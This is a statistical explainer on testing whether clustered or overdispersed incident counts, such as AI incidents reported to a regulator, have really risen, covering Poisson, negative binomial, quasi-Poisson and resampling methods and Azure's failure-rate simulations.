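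If the regulator's incidents come in pairs, 10 incidents followed by 20 means 5 causes followed by 10. The p-value is then the chance of 10 or more heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.15, three times the 0.049 for independent incidents. If they come in fives, there are 2 causes followed by 4, and the p-value is 0.34, as given earlier. If they come in tens, there is 1 cause followed by 2, and the p-value is 0.50, so the apparent doubling is not evidence of an increase.

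Clusters also make it harder to detect a real rise. With 54 independent incidents and equal exposure, the rate test has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm and a 77% chance of detecting a doubling. If the 54 incidents are 27 pairs, the same test has a 12% chance of a false alarm and a 73% chance of detecting a doubling.

Pandey and colleagues also prove that fixed-size clusters don't change the tradeoff between false alarms and misses, once the user adjusts the threshold to get the intended false alarm rate. The comparison keeps the number of causes fixed, so the number of incidents needed grows with cluster size. The regulator who needed about 54 independent incidents to detect a doubling would need about 108 if they came in pairs, and about 270 if they came in fives.

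### From dispersion to false alarms

Real clusters vary in size, so a regulator needs a formula that works for any φ. An approximate formula is easy to derive when counts are large.

For two periods with equal exposure, let D be the later incident count minus the earlier one. If the rate is the same in both periods, D averages zero. If the incidents are also independent, each count has a variance equal to its mean, μ, so D has variance 2μ, which is also the expected total count. For large counts, D is approximately normally distributed, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% detects an increase when D exceeds about 1.645 times the square root of the total count.

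With a dispersion ratio of φ, the variance of D is φ times as large, and its standard deviation is √φ times as large. The threshold hasn't moved, so it is now only 1.645/√φ standard deviations above zero. If Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, then

actual error rate ≈ 1 − Φ(z / √φ)

where z is 1.645 for a nominal 5% and 2.326 for a nominal 1%. The formula also works for unequal exposures, provided φ is the same in both periods.

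| Dispersion ratio φ | Actual error rate at a nominal 5% | Actual error rate at a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 21% | 12% |
| 12 | 32% | 25% |
| Limit as φ grows | 50% | 50% |

The limit on the error rate is 50% because, when nothing has changed, the later count is as likely to be lower than expected as higher.

A stricter threshold protects the regulator less than it seems to. When φ is 4, the false alarm rate is about four times the nominal rate at a 5% threshold, but twelve times at a 1% threshold. Very small p-values are therefore the least trustworthy when incidents cluster.

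The approximation can be rough for any one total. For clusters of five, it gives an error rate of 23%, well below the 34% for exactly 30 incidents. They differ because the test's cutoffs must be whole numbers, and the cutoffs at 30 happen to be unfavourable. If the regulator expects 30 incidents but the total can vary, an exact calculation over all possible totals gives about 24%. For pairs, the exact figure is about 10%, compared with 12% from the approximation, partly because the rate test is conservative even without clustering.

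Other tests that assume Poisson counts have the same weakness. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, simulated a problem from astronomy, in which researchers compare the number of particles from the direction of a possible source with the number from an empty patch of sky. They ran the field's standard test and three Bayesian tests on negative binomial counts with no real source. In all four tests, false alarms started to increase at a φ of about 1.1 and kept increasing up to 11, the largest value they tried. Bayesian tests therefore don't avoid the problem if they still assume Poisson counts.

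### Busier periods make it worse

When the rate varies, φ isn't a fixed property of the system. Dividing the variance μ + kμ² by the mean gives

φ = 1 + kμ

so the dispersion ratio grows with the expected count. Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, which makes k 0.04. With 15 expected incidents per period, φ is 1.6 and the false alarm rate is about 10%. With 150 it is 27%, and with 1,500 it is 42%.

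When the incident rate varies, more data makes the rate test less reliable, contrary to the usual advice. Two periods then nearly always differ a little, and large counts allow the test to detect those small differences. With only 3 incidents expected per period, φ would be 1.12 and the variation would hardly matter. A regulator counting deaths can therefore worry less about a varying rate than one counting policy violations, which are more common. But clusters are just as much of a problem for deaths, because their effect on φ doesn't depend on the number of incidents.

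*Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples* (2024) finds the same pattern in simulations of Poisson regression, a method that predicts counts from other variables. When the model omitted a variable that affected the counts, false alarms became more common as that variable's importance and the average count rose. This matches the formula, since omitting a variable leaves the rate varying in ways the model doesn't account for. Comparisons of AI incident counts risk the same false alarms if they leave out variables that affect the counts, such as the weather or the type of user.

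If exposure differs between the periods, φ differs too, and the smaller count limits how much the false alarm rate rises. Suppose k is 0.1 and the expected count is 10 in each period, so that φ is 2 and the false alarm rate is about 12%. If use grows tenfold and the later period's expected count rises to 100, its φ rises to 11, but the false alarm rate rises only to about 16%. The small earlier count already makes the comparison so uncertain that only a large difference would be statistically significant. With 100 expected in both periods, the false alarm rate would be 31%.

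### Why one long window before and after is never enough

Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem of noise if the rate varies and the regulator has only one window before the change and one after. It does if the rate is fixed, because the uncertainty about the rate then shrinks towards zero as exposure grows.

Pandey and colleagues show why. The estimated rate is the count divided by the exposure t, and in a single window its variance is

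E[L] / t + V[L]

A longer window shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, because the regulator still sees only one rate drawn from the distribution. Even a very precise estimate of that rate might provide little information about the distribution's average.

As both windows get longer, the result of the rate test comes to depend only on which window drew the higher rate. If the average rate hasn't changed, the later window draws the higher rate half the time, so the false alarm rate approaches 50%. If the average rate has risen, the test misses the rise whenever the later window draws the lower rate. For a k of 0.2 and a doubled average, this happens 14% of the time, even with unlimited exposure. In a numerical example by Pandey and colleagues, with a nominal error rate of 5%, the miss rate levels off at about 34%. They state the general result as a conjecture, but it follows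 fairly directly from the law of large numbers, because each window's estimate converges to the rate drawn for that window.

With many windows, the draws average out. If there are w windows of equal length and a total exposure of T, the variance of the estimated rate is

E[L] / T + V[L] / w

Both terms now shrink as windows accumulate. Pandey and colleagues leave out the first term but reach the same conclusion. In their numerical example, the miss rate falls to zero as the number of windows grows.

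Clinical trials benefit from this because each patient is in effect a separate window. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), which applies its methods to asthma, gives a formula for the variance of the total number of events. The inflation in that formula depends on the expected count per patient, not on the total. The same arithmetic applies to AI incidents. If k is 0.2 and the regulator expects 150 incidents, φ is 31 if they all come from one window, 4 if they come from ten, and 1.2 if they come from 150.

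However, adding more windows doesn't bring the rate test's false alarm rate down to 5%. If each window has an expected count of 15 and k is 0.2, φ is 4 and the test gives a false alarm about 21% of the time, whether there are ten windows or a thousand. The extra windows do provide a way to measure φ, from the spread of the counts between them, and the tests built on the negative binomial distribution need that measurement.

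The windows also have to be separate draws of the rate. Cutting a half-year into 26 weeks gives 26 counts, but if the same faulty model version was running throughout, the regulator has seen only one draw. Watching many sites at once has the same limitation. Ten hospitals with different staff and patients may count as ten windows for problems that arise locally, but if they all use the same model, they share whatever risk comes from it. A company that has released one new version may have only one window after the change, even if that window contains millions of sessions.

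Whether an alarm is false in this situation depends on what the regulator wants to know. If the underlying rate happened to be higher in the later window, people were in more danger during that period, and the rate test correctly detects the increase. That may be enough to justify a temporary halt. But it doesn't show that the new version is worse on average than the old one, or that the next half-year will be as bad.

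## The negative binomial test and other corrections

Two totals do not show how much the incident rate varies, so suppose the regulator has monthly counts for two years, with 10 incidents in the first year and 20 in the second. The spread between months of the same year gives a rough measure of overdispersion, which a test can then allow for.

### Negative binomial regression

The usual method assumes that each month's count has a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + kμ², and that the expected count μ follows

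log μ = log t + a + bx

Here t is the month's exposure, and x is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The earlier incident rate is e^a and the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is e^b, so b is zero if the rate didn't change. The term log t, called the *offset*, has its coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count when the rate stays the same.

Lawless (1987) considered some models of this type perhaps the most convenient way to handle overdispersed counts. One convenience is that the analyst can add terms, such as the season or the share of driving done at night. A term that explains real variation in the rate reduces the variation left for k to account for, which makes the test more sensitive.

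The precision of b depends on how much information each month contributes. A month with expected count μ contributes μ/(1 + kμ), according to *Sample size calculation for negative binomial outcomes*, part of the documentation for gsDesignNB, a software package for planning clinical trials. This is close to μ when kμ is small, so information grows almost in proportion to the expected number of incidents. As kμ increases, the information levels off at 1/k, because even a very busy month is only one draw of the rate.

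If exposure is the same in every month of a period, the information adds up to a simple test statistic:

z = log(rate ratio) / √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + k(1/m₀ + 1/m₁))

where the logarithm is natural, n₀ and n₁ are the incident counts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of months. The first two terms under the root are the Poisson variance, which shrinks as incidents accumulate. The term with k shrinks only as months accumulate.

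For 10 incidents in one 12-month period and 20 in the next, z is 0.693 / √(0.15 + k/6). The one-sided p-value is about 0.04 if k is 0, 0.08 if k is 0.5 and 0.14 if k is 1.5. When k is 0.5, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is 71% of its mean. That is a lot of variation, but much less would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

The formula treats every month as a separate draw of the rate. If one model version ran all year, m should be closer to 1 than to 12. With k at 0.5, using one draw per year raises the p-value from 0.08 to 0.26.

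Uneven exposure within a period also adds uncertainty. gsDesignNB allows for it by multiplying k by the average squared exposure divided by the square of the average exposure. If use triples steadily over 12 months, this correction raises k by about 10%, so it is small for most systems.

The notation for these formulas varies. Many papers in ecology and epidemiology use k for the reciprocal of the k used here, so in those papers a small k means strong overdispersion. Another misprint is in the variance that Pandey and colleagues give for this test. Its Poisson part is half what it should be when the two groups are the same size, which makes z too large.

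### Wald, likelihood-ratio and score tests

The z above comes from a *Wald test*, which divides the estimated log rate ratio by its standard error. One common alternative is the *likelihood-ratio test*, which fits the model twice, once with b free and once with b fixed at zero. Its z is the square root of twice the difference in log likelihood. Another is the *score test*, which fits only the model with b fixed at zero and measures how steeply the log likelihood rises as b moves away from zero.

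When k is known, the choice makes little difference for the regulator's data. The last column of the table gives the p-values from the exact test described below.

| k | Wald | Likelihood ratio | Score | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.098 |
| 1.5 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.166 |

The choice of test matters a great deal when one of the counts is zero. *Small Sample Estimation of Negative Binomial Dispersion, with applications to SAGE data* (Robinson and Smyth, 2007) gives an example from genetics, where researchers count copies of a gene's messenger RNA in a few tissue samples. One group has counts of 0 and 0, the other has 6 and 8, and k is 0.5. The two-sided p-value is 0.002 from the likelihood-ratio test, 0.024 from the score test and 0.999 from the Wald test.

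The Wald test fails because the standard error of the log ratio grows without limit as one of the estimated rates approaches zero. Even when Robinson and Smyth replace 6 and 8 with 6,000 and 8,000, the Wald p-value stays at 0.999. The score test has a milder form of the problem, since its z levels off at about 2.83 however extreme the counts become. A regulator should not use the Wald test for the worst harms, because the earlier period often has no incidents.

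All three tests also rely on large-sample approximations, so with only a few months of data their actual error rates can differ from the nominal rate.

### The exact negative binomial test

Robinson and Smyth avoid those approximations in the same way as Przyborowski and Wilenski did for Poisson counts, by taking the total as given and looking only at how it divides. If all months have the same exposure and the rate did not rise, the total over m months is negative binomial with dispersion k/m. The probability that n₁ of the n incidents fall in the later period is then

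C(n₁ + m₁/k − 1, n₁) × C(n₀ + m₀/k − 1, n₀) / C(n + (m₀ + m₁)/k − 1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which the gamma function extends to fractions. The unknown average rate has dropped out. Adding up the probabilities from n₁ to n gives the one-sided p-value, and as k approaches zero the result approaches that of the rate test.

The exact test works even when one year has no incidents. With none in the first year and five in the second, the p-value is 0.031 if k is 0, 0.038 if k is 0.5 and 0.051 if k is 1.5. The p-value changes less with k than it did for counts of 10 and 20 because a varying rate adds little to the variance of very small counts.

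The test is exact only if every month has equal exposure and k is known. When exposures differ, Robinson and Smyth first replace each count with the one at the same percentile of the distribution for a common exposure, which makes the result approximate. A wrong k gives a wrong p-value even if the probabilities are summed correctly.

### Estimating k from a few sparse months

Every test so far needs a value for k, which a regulator with few incidents can hardly estimate. When Pandey and colleagues compared the rate test with the Wald test on simulated data, they weren't sure how to estimate k, so they gave the Wald test the true value, which no regulator would have.

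A simple estimate comes from rearranging the variance formula. Within a period of equal monthly exposure,

k ≈ (variance of the monthly counts − mean) / mean²

Most software uses maximum likelihood instead, which has the same problem. If k is really 0.5 and each year has five incidents, then in 61% of records the incidents happen to be spread so evenly over the months that the maximum-likelihood estimate of k is exactly zero. With 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the other, the estimate is still zero roughly one time in six.

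Some software switches to a Poisson model when the data show no overdispersion. The test in gsDesignNB does this, according to the package's *Score vs Wald tests and sample-size recommendations*. A regulator who doesn't check for this switch could report a Poisson result as a negative binomial one.

Estimates of k also tend to err in the dangerous direction, by being too low. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, simulated 10,000 datasets for each of many combinations of mean, dispersion and sample size, with the spread of infectious diseases in mind. Small samples tended to understate the overdispersion, and serious overestimates were very rare. For strongly overdispersed counts (k of 1 or more), 100 observations gave accurate estimates, 30 gave estimates whose median was about right but which were often much too low, and 10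 were unreliable. The regulator has 24 months of data, which is much closer to 10 observations than to 100.

Lloyd-Smith's explanation is that overdispersion shows up mainly in rare, very large counts, and a short record often contains none. A company that has a disastrous month once every five years will usually look steady in a two-year record. Confidence intervals for k contain the true value less often than they should, because an estimate that underestimates overdispersion also makes its own interval too narrow.

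Underestimating k brings the false alarms back. Suppose the true k is 1.5 and incidents occur at the regulator's average of 1.25 a month. If the regulator estimates k as 0.5, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm about 11% of the time. If the estimate is zero, the test does so about 17% of the time, the same as a test that ignores overdispersion.

Missing data can make this worse. Lloyd-Smith found that losing observations of zero biases k no matter how much data there is, whereas overlooking a fixed share of all events reduces precision somewhat but doesn't bias k in large samples. An analyst who builds monthly counts from a list of incidents could easily omit the zeros, because a month without incidents has no entry in the list.

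One solution is to estimate k from several records together. Robinson and Smyth had as few as two or three tissue samples but counts for thousands of genes, so they assumed that all genes share the same k and estimated it from all of them. A regulator could do the same with the monthly counts of 50 operators, if it's reasonable to assume that their rates fluctuate to a similar degree.

Ordinary maximum likelihood is a poor tool for this. It treats each gene's fitted mean as if it were the true one, and since the fitted mean always sits closer to the data, the leftover variation looks too small. In Robinson and Smyth's simulations with 100 genes and three samples each, it grossly underestimated k in every scenario. They use a *conditional* likelihood, which again takes each series' total as given so that its mean drops out. For M months of equal exposure with counts y and total n, it picks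 the k that maximises

Σ log Γ(y + 1/k) + log Γ(M/k) − log Γ(n + M/k) − M log Γ(1/k)

summed over all the series. With unequal exposures, they first apply the same percentile adjustment as in their exact test.

This calculation needs a separate mean for each operator. If the regulator pools all the counts, differences between safe and unsafe operators look like fluctuations, and the estimate of k will usually be too high.

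### Tests for overdispersion

An analyst might check for overdispersion first and use the rate test if there is no sign of it. The common check starts by fitting a separate rate to each period, because otherwise a real rise would look like extra variation. For each month, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. Adding up these values and dividing by the number of months minus the number of fitted rates (here 24 − 2 = 22) gives an estimate of φ.

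In a short record, a dispersion statistic above 1 is not enough to show overdispersion, because a true Poisson process gives a value above 1 nearly half the time, although the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Modeling count data* treats such a value as a sign of overdispersion. With 22 degrees of freedom, the statistic has to exceed about 1.54 to be significant at the 5% level.

For the regulator's counts, a k of 0.5 would produce an average value of 1.56, so the check would detect it a little less than half the time. Yet a k of 0.5 is more than enough to make the rise from 10 to 20 insignificant. With five incidents in each year, the check would detect the same k only 9% of the time. Passing the check on a sparse record is therefore very weak evidence that the rate test is valid, and a regulator who relies on it will use the test in many cases where it isn't.

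The 1.54 threshold comes from a chi-square approximation. Wood, in *Assessing goodness of fit for Poisson and negative binomial models*, warns that this approximation is poor when the mean count is below about one, as it is in the regulator's first year. A simulation avoids the approximation. If incidents are independent and exposure is equal, each of the 10 incidents in the first year and the 20 in the second was equally likely to fall in any month of its year. The analyst can scatter them at random this way thousands of times and see how often the spread is at least as large as in the real data. This gives a correct p-value but does little to increase the test's power.

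### Quasi-Poisson scaling

A simpler correction is *quasi-Poisson* regression, which assumes that the variance is φμ and estimates φ from the data, usually with the ratio just described. The estimated rates are the same as in a Poisson model and only the inference changes, according to the documentation of topmodels, another statistical software package. The standard error grows by a factor of √φ, so z shrinks by the same factor.

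If φ is 1.6, the regulator's z falls from 1.79 to 1.41 and the p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.08. The negative binomial test with a k of 0.5 gives about the same result, because both describe about the same spread at 1.25 incidents a month. If the estimate of φ is below 1, the cautious choice is to leave z unchanged, since dividing by √φ would make the evidence look stronger only because the incidents happened to be evenly spread.

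Quasi-Poisson scaling suits incidents that come in clusters, where φ stays the same as exposure grows. Negative binomial regression suits a varying rate, where φ grows with exposure. The two methods give different results when exposure changes a lot. Suppose one year had 10 incidents and the next had 200 with ten times the exposure, so that the estimated rate doubled. If φ was 2 in the first year and stays at 2, as quasi-Poisson scaling assumes, the p-value is 0.065. If φ was 2 because k is 1.2, it grows in the second year, and the negative binomial p-value is 0.10.

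The two methods also weight the months differently. *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression* (Ver Hoef and Boveng, 2007) gives an example in which this difference in weighting changed an estimate of harbour seal numbers by a factor of two. Observers counted seals from the air at 423 sites in Alaska over ten days in August 1998, and the regression adjusted the counts to the best date for seeing seals. The estimate was 38,884 seals with the quasi-Poisson method and 80,609 with the negative binomial.

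An observation's weight is μ/φ in quasi-Poisson regression, so a site with ten times as many seals has ten times the weight. In negative binomial regression the weight is μ/(1 + kμ), which levels off as μ grows, so small sites have almost as much weight as large ones. Counts at the small sites seemed to fall steeply over those few days, probably by chance, and the negative binomial model applied much of that fall to the large sites too. Ver Hoef and Boveng preferred the quasi-Poisson estimate because most of the seals were at the large sites.

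Quasi-Poisson and negative binomial regression can estimate different AI incident rates from the same data. Suppose a chatbot had 10 incidents in a month with 1 million sessions and 20 in a month with 10 million. Quasi-Poisson regression estimates the rate as 30 incidents in 11 million sessions, or 2.7 per million. Negative binomial regression with a large k comes close to the plain average of the two monthly rates, 10 and 2 per million, which is 6 per million. The quasi-Poisson estimate describes the risk in a typical session, while the negative binomial estimate describes the risk in a typical month. A regulator concerned with how many people are harmed per session should usually prefer the quasi-Poisson estimate.

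Ver Hoef and Boveng also suggest using the data to help choose between the models, by grouping observations with similar expected counts and plotting the average squared deviation against the mean. A straight line favours quasi-Poisson and an upward curve favours the negative binomial. The plot was informative with hundreds of sites, but 24 sparse months will rarely show a clear shape.

### Counting causes instead of incidents

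If investigators can trace incidents to their causes, the regulator can apply the rate test to the number of causes, without needing φ or k. The test is valid if the causes arrive independently at a steady rate.

When cluster sizes vary, counting causes can also be much more efficient than counting incidents. In the earlier example, nine causes in ten produce one incident and the tenth produces ten, so φ is 5.7. A record of 54 incidents would contain about 28 causes. If the regulator counts incidents and corrects for φ, the record carries as much information as 54/5.7, or about 9, independent incidents. If the regulator counts causes, the record carries as much information as 28, because the random sizes of the clusters no longer add noise.

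However, the test can't detect a rise in the number of incidents *per cause*. Suppose the first year had five causes with two incidents each and the second had five causes with four each. Incidents doubled from 10 to 20, but the number of causes stayed at five, so the p-value is 0.62. The doubling could still reflect a serious deterioration, for example if the company now takes twice as long to withdraw a faulty update or sends each update to twice as many users before checking it.

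A second test can cover this gap by comparing cluster sizes. In the example, the five largest of the ten clusters all fell in the second year. If size were unrelated to year, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, or 0.004. This is strong evidence that causes became more harmful, but there is no evidence that they became more frequent. A regulator who runs both tests has two chances of a false alarm and should correct for this, most simply by halving the significance threshold for each test.

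The grouping also has to follow the same rule in both periods. Investigators need time to link incidents, so the most recent ones are more likely to be recorded as separate causes, which alone can make the number of causes seem to rise. Ten users who manipulate a chatbot with the same trick might also count as one cause or ten, depending on the definition, and a company that wants to show improvement could call the model itself the cause of every incident. It would be safer to write the rule down in advance and have people apply it without knowing which period each incident came from.

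### Resampling whole clusters

Another approach keeps the incident counts but moves each cluster between years as a unit. If exposure was equal and nothing changed, each cause was as likely to occur in the second year as in the first, however many incidents it produced. The analyst can therefore toss a coin for each cause, assign all its incidents to the year that comes up, and repeat the process many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the second year gets at least as many incidents as it actually had.

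Suppose the first year had 10 unrelated incidents, and the second had 10 unrelated incidents plus 10 caused by one faulty update. The rate test on incidents gives a p-value of 0.049. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 causes, to decide which year its incidents fall in, gives 0.29, because the faulty update accounts for the difference between the years and the coin is equally likely to put it in either one. This method responds to larger clusters as well as to more of them, unlike a count of causes, though not very strongly. It gives 0.22 for the five clusters of two followed by five of four.

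If the causes are unknown, the analyst can resample larger units that are likely to contain whole clusters, such as months or hospitals. The *cluster bootstrap* draws these units at random with replacement, keeps all the incidents and exposure from each, and recalculates the rate ratio. The spread of these ratios over several thousand repetitions gives a confidence interval without assuming how the variance depends on the mean. But the resampled data can't include a month worse than the worst on record, so with few units the bootstrap understates the uncertainty, for the same reason that small samples understate k.

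A *permutation test* instead shuffles the months between the two years and checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Plain shuffling assumes the months are interchangeable, which isn't true if exposure or overdispersion changed between the years. In *Semi‐parametric analysis of overdispersed count and metric data with varying follow‐up times*, Konietschke, Friede and Pauly (2018) deal with this by dividing each shuffle's log rate ratio by its own standard error and shuffling the counts and exposures separately. They prove that the method is correct in large samples and recommend it for small ones, where the likelihood-based tests gave too many false alarms in their simulations.

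Resampling can't make up for having too few independent units. If the regulator's 30 incidents came from only four causes, no split between the years could be significant at 5%, just as no split of four independent incidents could be.

### Break-even dispersion

Often the regulator knows neither the causes nor a trustworthy value of φ. It is still possible to work out how large φ would have to be to overturn the finding. Dividing z by √φ brings it down to the 5% threshold of 1.645 when

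φ = (z / 1.645)²

This value is the *break-even dispersion*. If the true φ is larger, the Poisson finding is no longer significant at 5%. A 2.5% threshold uses 1.96 instead of 1.645.

For 10 incidents and then 20, the z of 1.79 gives a break-even φ of 1.18. The rate test's p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a z of 1.65, which lowers the break-even to 1.01. Since φ is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen incident belongs to, three pairs among the 30 incidents would raise it to 1.2, above both break-even values, and the increase would no longer be statistically significant.

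If the count rises from 100 incidents to 200, the rate also doubles, but the break-even is 11.8. Clustering could explain that rise only if the typical incident belonged to a group of about 12. An investigator can judge whether this is plausible by reading a sample of the reports, which is much easier than estimating φ to one decimal place.

A drug trial that Konietschke and colleagues reanalysed illustrates the check. Sixty people with multiple sclerosis received either acyclovir or a placebo, and those on acyclovir had about a third fewer relapses. Poisson regression gave a z of 2.54 and a two-sided p-value of 0.011. With the two-sided threshold of 1.96, the break-even φ is 1.68. The variance of the relapse counts was 2.1 times the mean in the placebo group and 1.5 times in the treated group, giving an effective φ of 1.72 for the comparison. This is just above the break-even, and methods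 that allow for overdispersion gave p-values between 0.05 and 0.07.

The trial had 60 patients from whom to estimate φ, but a regulator comparing two years may have to guess it. The comparison depends on φ for the yearly totals, and a φ estimated from monthly counts can be much smaller, for example if one model version ran all year. A monthly φ below the break-even is therefore not enough to confirm a rise unless there is reason to think the months were independent.

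## Simulation studies of the tests

A simulation can measure a test's actual error rate because the researcher sets the incident rate and so knows whether it changed. The researcher simulates two periods with the same incident rate thousands of times, runs the test on each pair, and counts how often it reports an increase, which is always a false alarm here. Repeating this with a higher rate in the later period shows how often the test misses a real increase.

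### The Azure simulations

In 2019, Pandey and colleagues wanted to use the rate test at Azure but knew that reboot counts there were overdispersed. They simulated two groups of machines with the same failure rate, first as a Poisson process and then as a compound Poisson process. They recorded the false alarms at every nominal error rate from 0 to 100%.

On Poisson data, the actual error rate matched the nominal rate. On compound Poisson data, the actual rate rose sharply to about 30% at small nominal rates, then climbed slowly to about 60%, and rose steeply to 100% only at the highest nominal rates.

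The inflation formula for large counts gives similar numbers. It predicts that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 30% if φ is about 10, and that a test with a nominal rate of 1% reaches the same actual rate if φ is about 20. An Azure computer typically runs ten virtual machines, so a φ of 10 or more is plausible there.

### Resetting the threshold

Pandey and colleagues kept the test but changed its threshold. They used simulation to find the actual error rate that each nominal rate produces, so a user can choose the nominal rate that gives the actual rate they want. For Azure, they built this look-up table from a compound Poisson process whose mean and variance matched the company's data.

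By the same large-count formula, keeping the actual error rate at 5% requires a nominal threshold of 1% if φ is 2, 0.05% if φ is 4, and about one in ten million if φ is 10.

A single table is useful only if it works for different failure rates and amounts of data. Pandey and colleagues had no proof that it would, but the table stayed fairly stable when they varied both in simulations. The formula predicts this for clusters, because their φ doesn't depend on exposure. If the rate itself varies between periods, φ grows with the expected count, so each amount of exposure needs its own table.

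The table also fails when there are few causes. Suppose 30 incidents came in three clusters of ten, with equal exposure in the two periods. If the underlying rate did not change, all three clusters fall in the later period one time in eight. The rate test then gives a p-value of about one in a billion, which is below the threshold of one in ten million. For this total, the reset test therefore still has an actual error rate of 12.5%, and the rate can be brought below 5% only by setting the threshold so low that the test never finds an increase.

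The main difficulty is knowing how large the clusters are. If the table uses a φ of 5 and the true value is 10, the false-positive rate is about 12% instead of the intended 5%. Azure can estimate φ from a long record of failures, but a regulator with 30 incidents can't. Past clusters can also be a poor guide to future ones. If a company that used to release updates gradually now sends them to all its users at once, its next cluster could be far larger than any on record.

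### Why relabelling p-values changes nothing

In 2020, Pandey and colleagues proved more generally that replacing the binomial distribution in the rate test with any other distribution over the same counts changes the p-values but not the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

When the total is fixed at, say, 30 incidents, one-sided tests can differ only in how many incidents must fall in the later period to raise the alarm. If the cutoff is 20, a count of 20 has a p-value of 0.049 if the incidents are independent and 0.34 if they come in fives, but the alarm is raised on the same data either way. Assuming a different distribution can therefore only change the cutoff, which the user could also do by changing the p-value threshold.

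In the 2019 simulations, Pandey and colleagues tried to make the test more powerful by multiplying both counts by 25, or by 0.1, before running it. This changed the p-values, but the curves of misses against false alarms lay on top of one another.

They conclude that, for this trade-off, working out the correct distribution for clustered data would be a waste of time. That is right for a single comparison, but their proof holds the total number of incidents fixed. When a user applies one threshold to comparisons of different sizes, the choice of distribution can change which one looks most suspicious.

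For example, suppose one operator's incidents rise from 10 to 20 and another's from 100 to 130, at equal exposure. The rate test gives p-values of 0.049 and about 0.03, so the evidence of an increase looks stronger for the second operator. If each operator's rate varies between periods with a standard deviation of 32% of its mean (k = 0.1), the negative binomial Wald test gives about 0.12 and 0.29, and the evidence looks stronger for the first. A regulator deciding which operator to investigate first would therefore benefit from using the right distribution.

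### Whether clustering costs power

The 2019 simulations also measured how often the rate test missed a real rise. At the same actual false-alarm rate, the test missed about as many rises in compound Poisson data as in Poisson data. Pandey and colleagues called this a "pleasant surprise" and concluded that the test is just as powerful on clustered failures once the user resets the threshold.

But both processes had the same number of causes, as in their proof for fixed-size clusters, whereas a regulator has a fixed number of recorded incidents. Suppose there are 120 incidents, exposure is equal, and the regulator has set the threshold so that the actual false-positive rate is 5%. The power to detect a doubling is then about 98% if the incidents are independent, 84% if they come in pairs, 49% if they come in fives, and 30% if they come in tens.

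Clustering reduces power if the clusters vary in size, even when the number of causes is held fixed. In 2020, Pandey and colleagues simulated causes that could each affect up to *l* machines, with a 70% chance of bringing down each one. The trade-off was worse than for Poisson data, but it improved as *l* grew, even though the counts became more overdispersed. They present this as evidence that a larger violation of a test's assumptions can improve its performance.

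The result is less paradoxical if we separate the average cluster size from the variation around it, because only the variation adds noise to the comparison. As *l* grows, the clusters become larger but more similar in relative size. If C is the number of incidents per cause, the incident count carries a fraction E[C]²/E[C²] of the information in the number of causes. In the simulation, this fraction is 82% when *l* is 2 and 96% when *l* is 10.

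Real clusters can vary much more in size. Pandey and colleagues mention that network switches and power units can also fail, which may affect many computers at once. If 99 causes in 100 bring down ten machines each and the hundredth brings down 1,000, the fraction falls to 4%. A count of interruptions from 200 causes then carries about as much information as a count of 8 independent incidents.

The rate test also lost power in the 2019 simulations when failures triggered one another. Pandey and colleagues drew the gaps between failures from a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, which makes another failure most likely just after the last one. At the same actual error rate, the test missed more real rises than it did on Poisson or compound Poisson data. For this distribution, φ approaches 5 in long records, so each failure provides roughly a fifth as much information as an independent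 one. The test probably lost power here because there are no separate causes to hold fixed.

Simulations in other fields usually fix the expected count and vary the overdispersion, which is closer to the regulator's situation. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms* did this for field trials of genetically modified plants, using a negative binomial likelihood-ratio test and 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. The test had more power when overdispersion was lower and when the mean count was larger.

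Zhu and Lakkis (2013), in *Sample size calculation for comparing two negative binomial rates*, give a formula for planning such comparisons. In the version that gsDesignNB uses, and with equal exposure each month, the number of months needed in each period is

m = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁ + 2k) / (log of the rate ratio)²

for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the expected monthly counts before and after the rise. If the regulator expects 10 incidents a year and wants to detect a doubling, each period has to last about 23 months if k is 0, 36 if k is 0.5, and 49 if k is 1. For a system with 10 incidents a *month*, the requirement goes from 2 months if k is 0 to 15 if k is 0.5. These figures again treat each month as a separate draw of the rate.

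### How Microsoft uses the test

Pandey and colleagues coded the rate test and its look-up table in Kusto, Azure's data-processing system, and report that teams use the test extensively. Before releasing software, for example, Azure runs artificial workloads on two groups of machines, one with the new software and one without, and uses the test to compare their failure rates. By 2020 this had uncovered some problems in changes such as Intel microcode updates.

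Another tool estimates how long engineers should wait before deciding whether an update is safe. It simulates Poisson data to find the exposure needed for a given power. The 2019 paper describes this exposure as sufficient for clustered failures, since it reports no loss of power, while the 2020 paper more cautiously calls it a minimum for overdispersed data.

The caution is justified if engineers enter the rate of interruptions rather than the rate of causes. The tool might then recommend waiting for about 54 interruptions, which would give 80% power to detect a doubling if the interruptions were independent. If each cause produces ten interruptions, those 54 come from only five or six causes, and the power is below 20%.

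Azure also uses the p-values to decide which computers need attention. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a computer that runs ten virtual machines for ten days is expected to have 0.03 interruptions, so in 97 cases out of 100 it has none. A single interruption would make its estimated rate 365 per 100 machine-years, compared with about 10 for the whole fleet, so a ranking by estimated rates would mostly reflect chance. Ranking computers by the p-value from comparing each one with the fleet is more stable.

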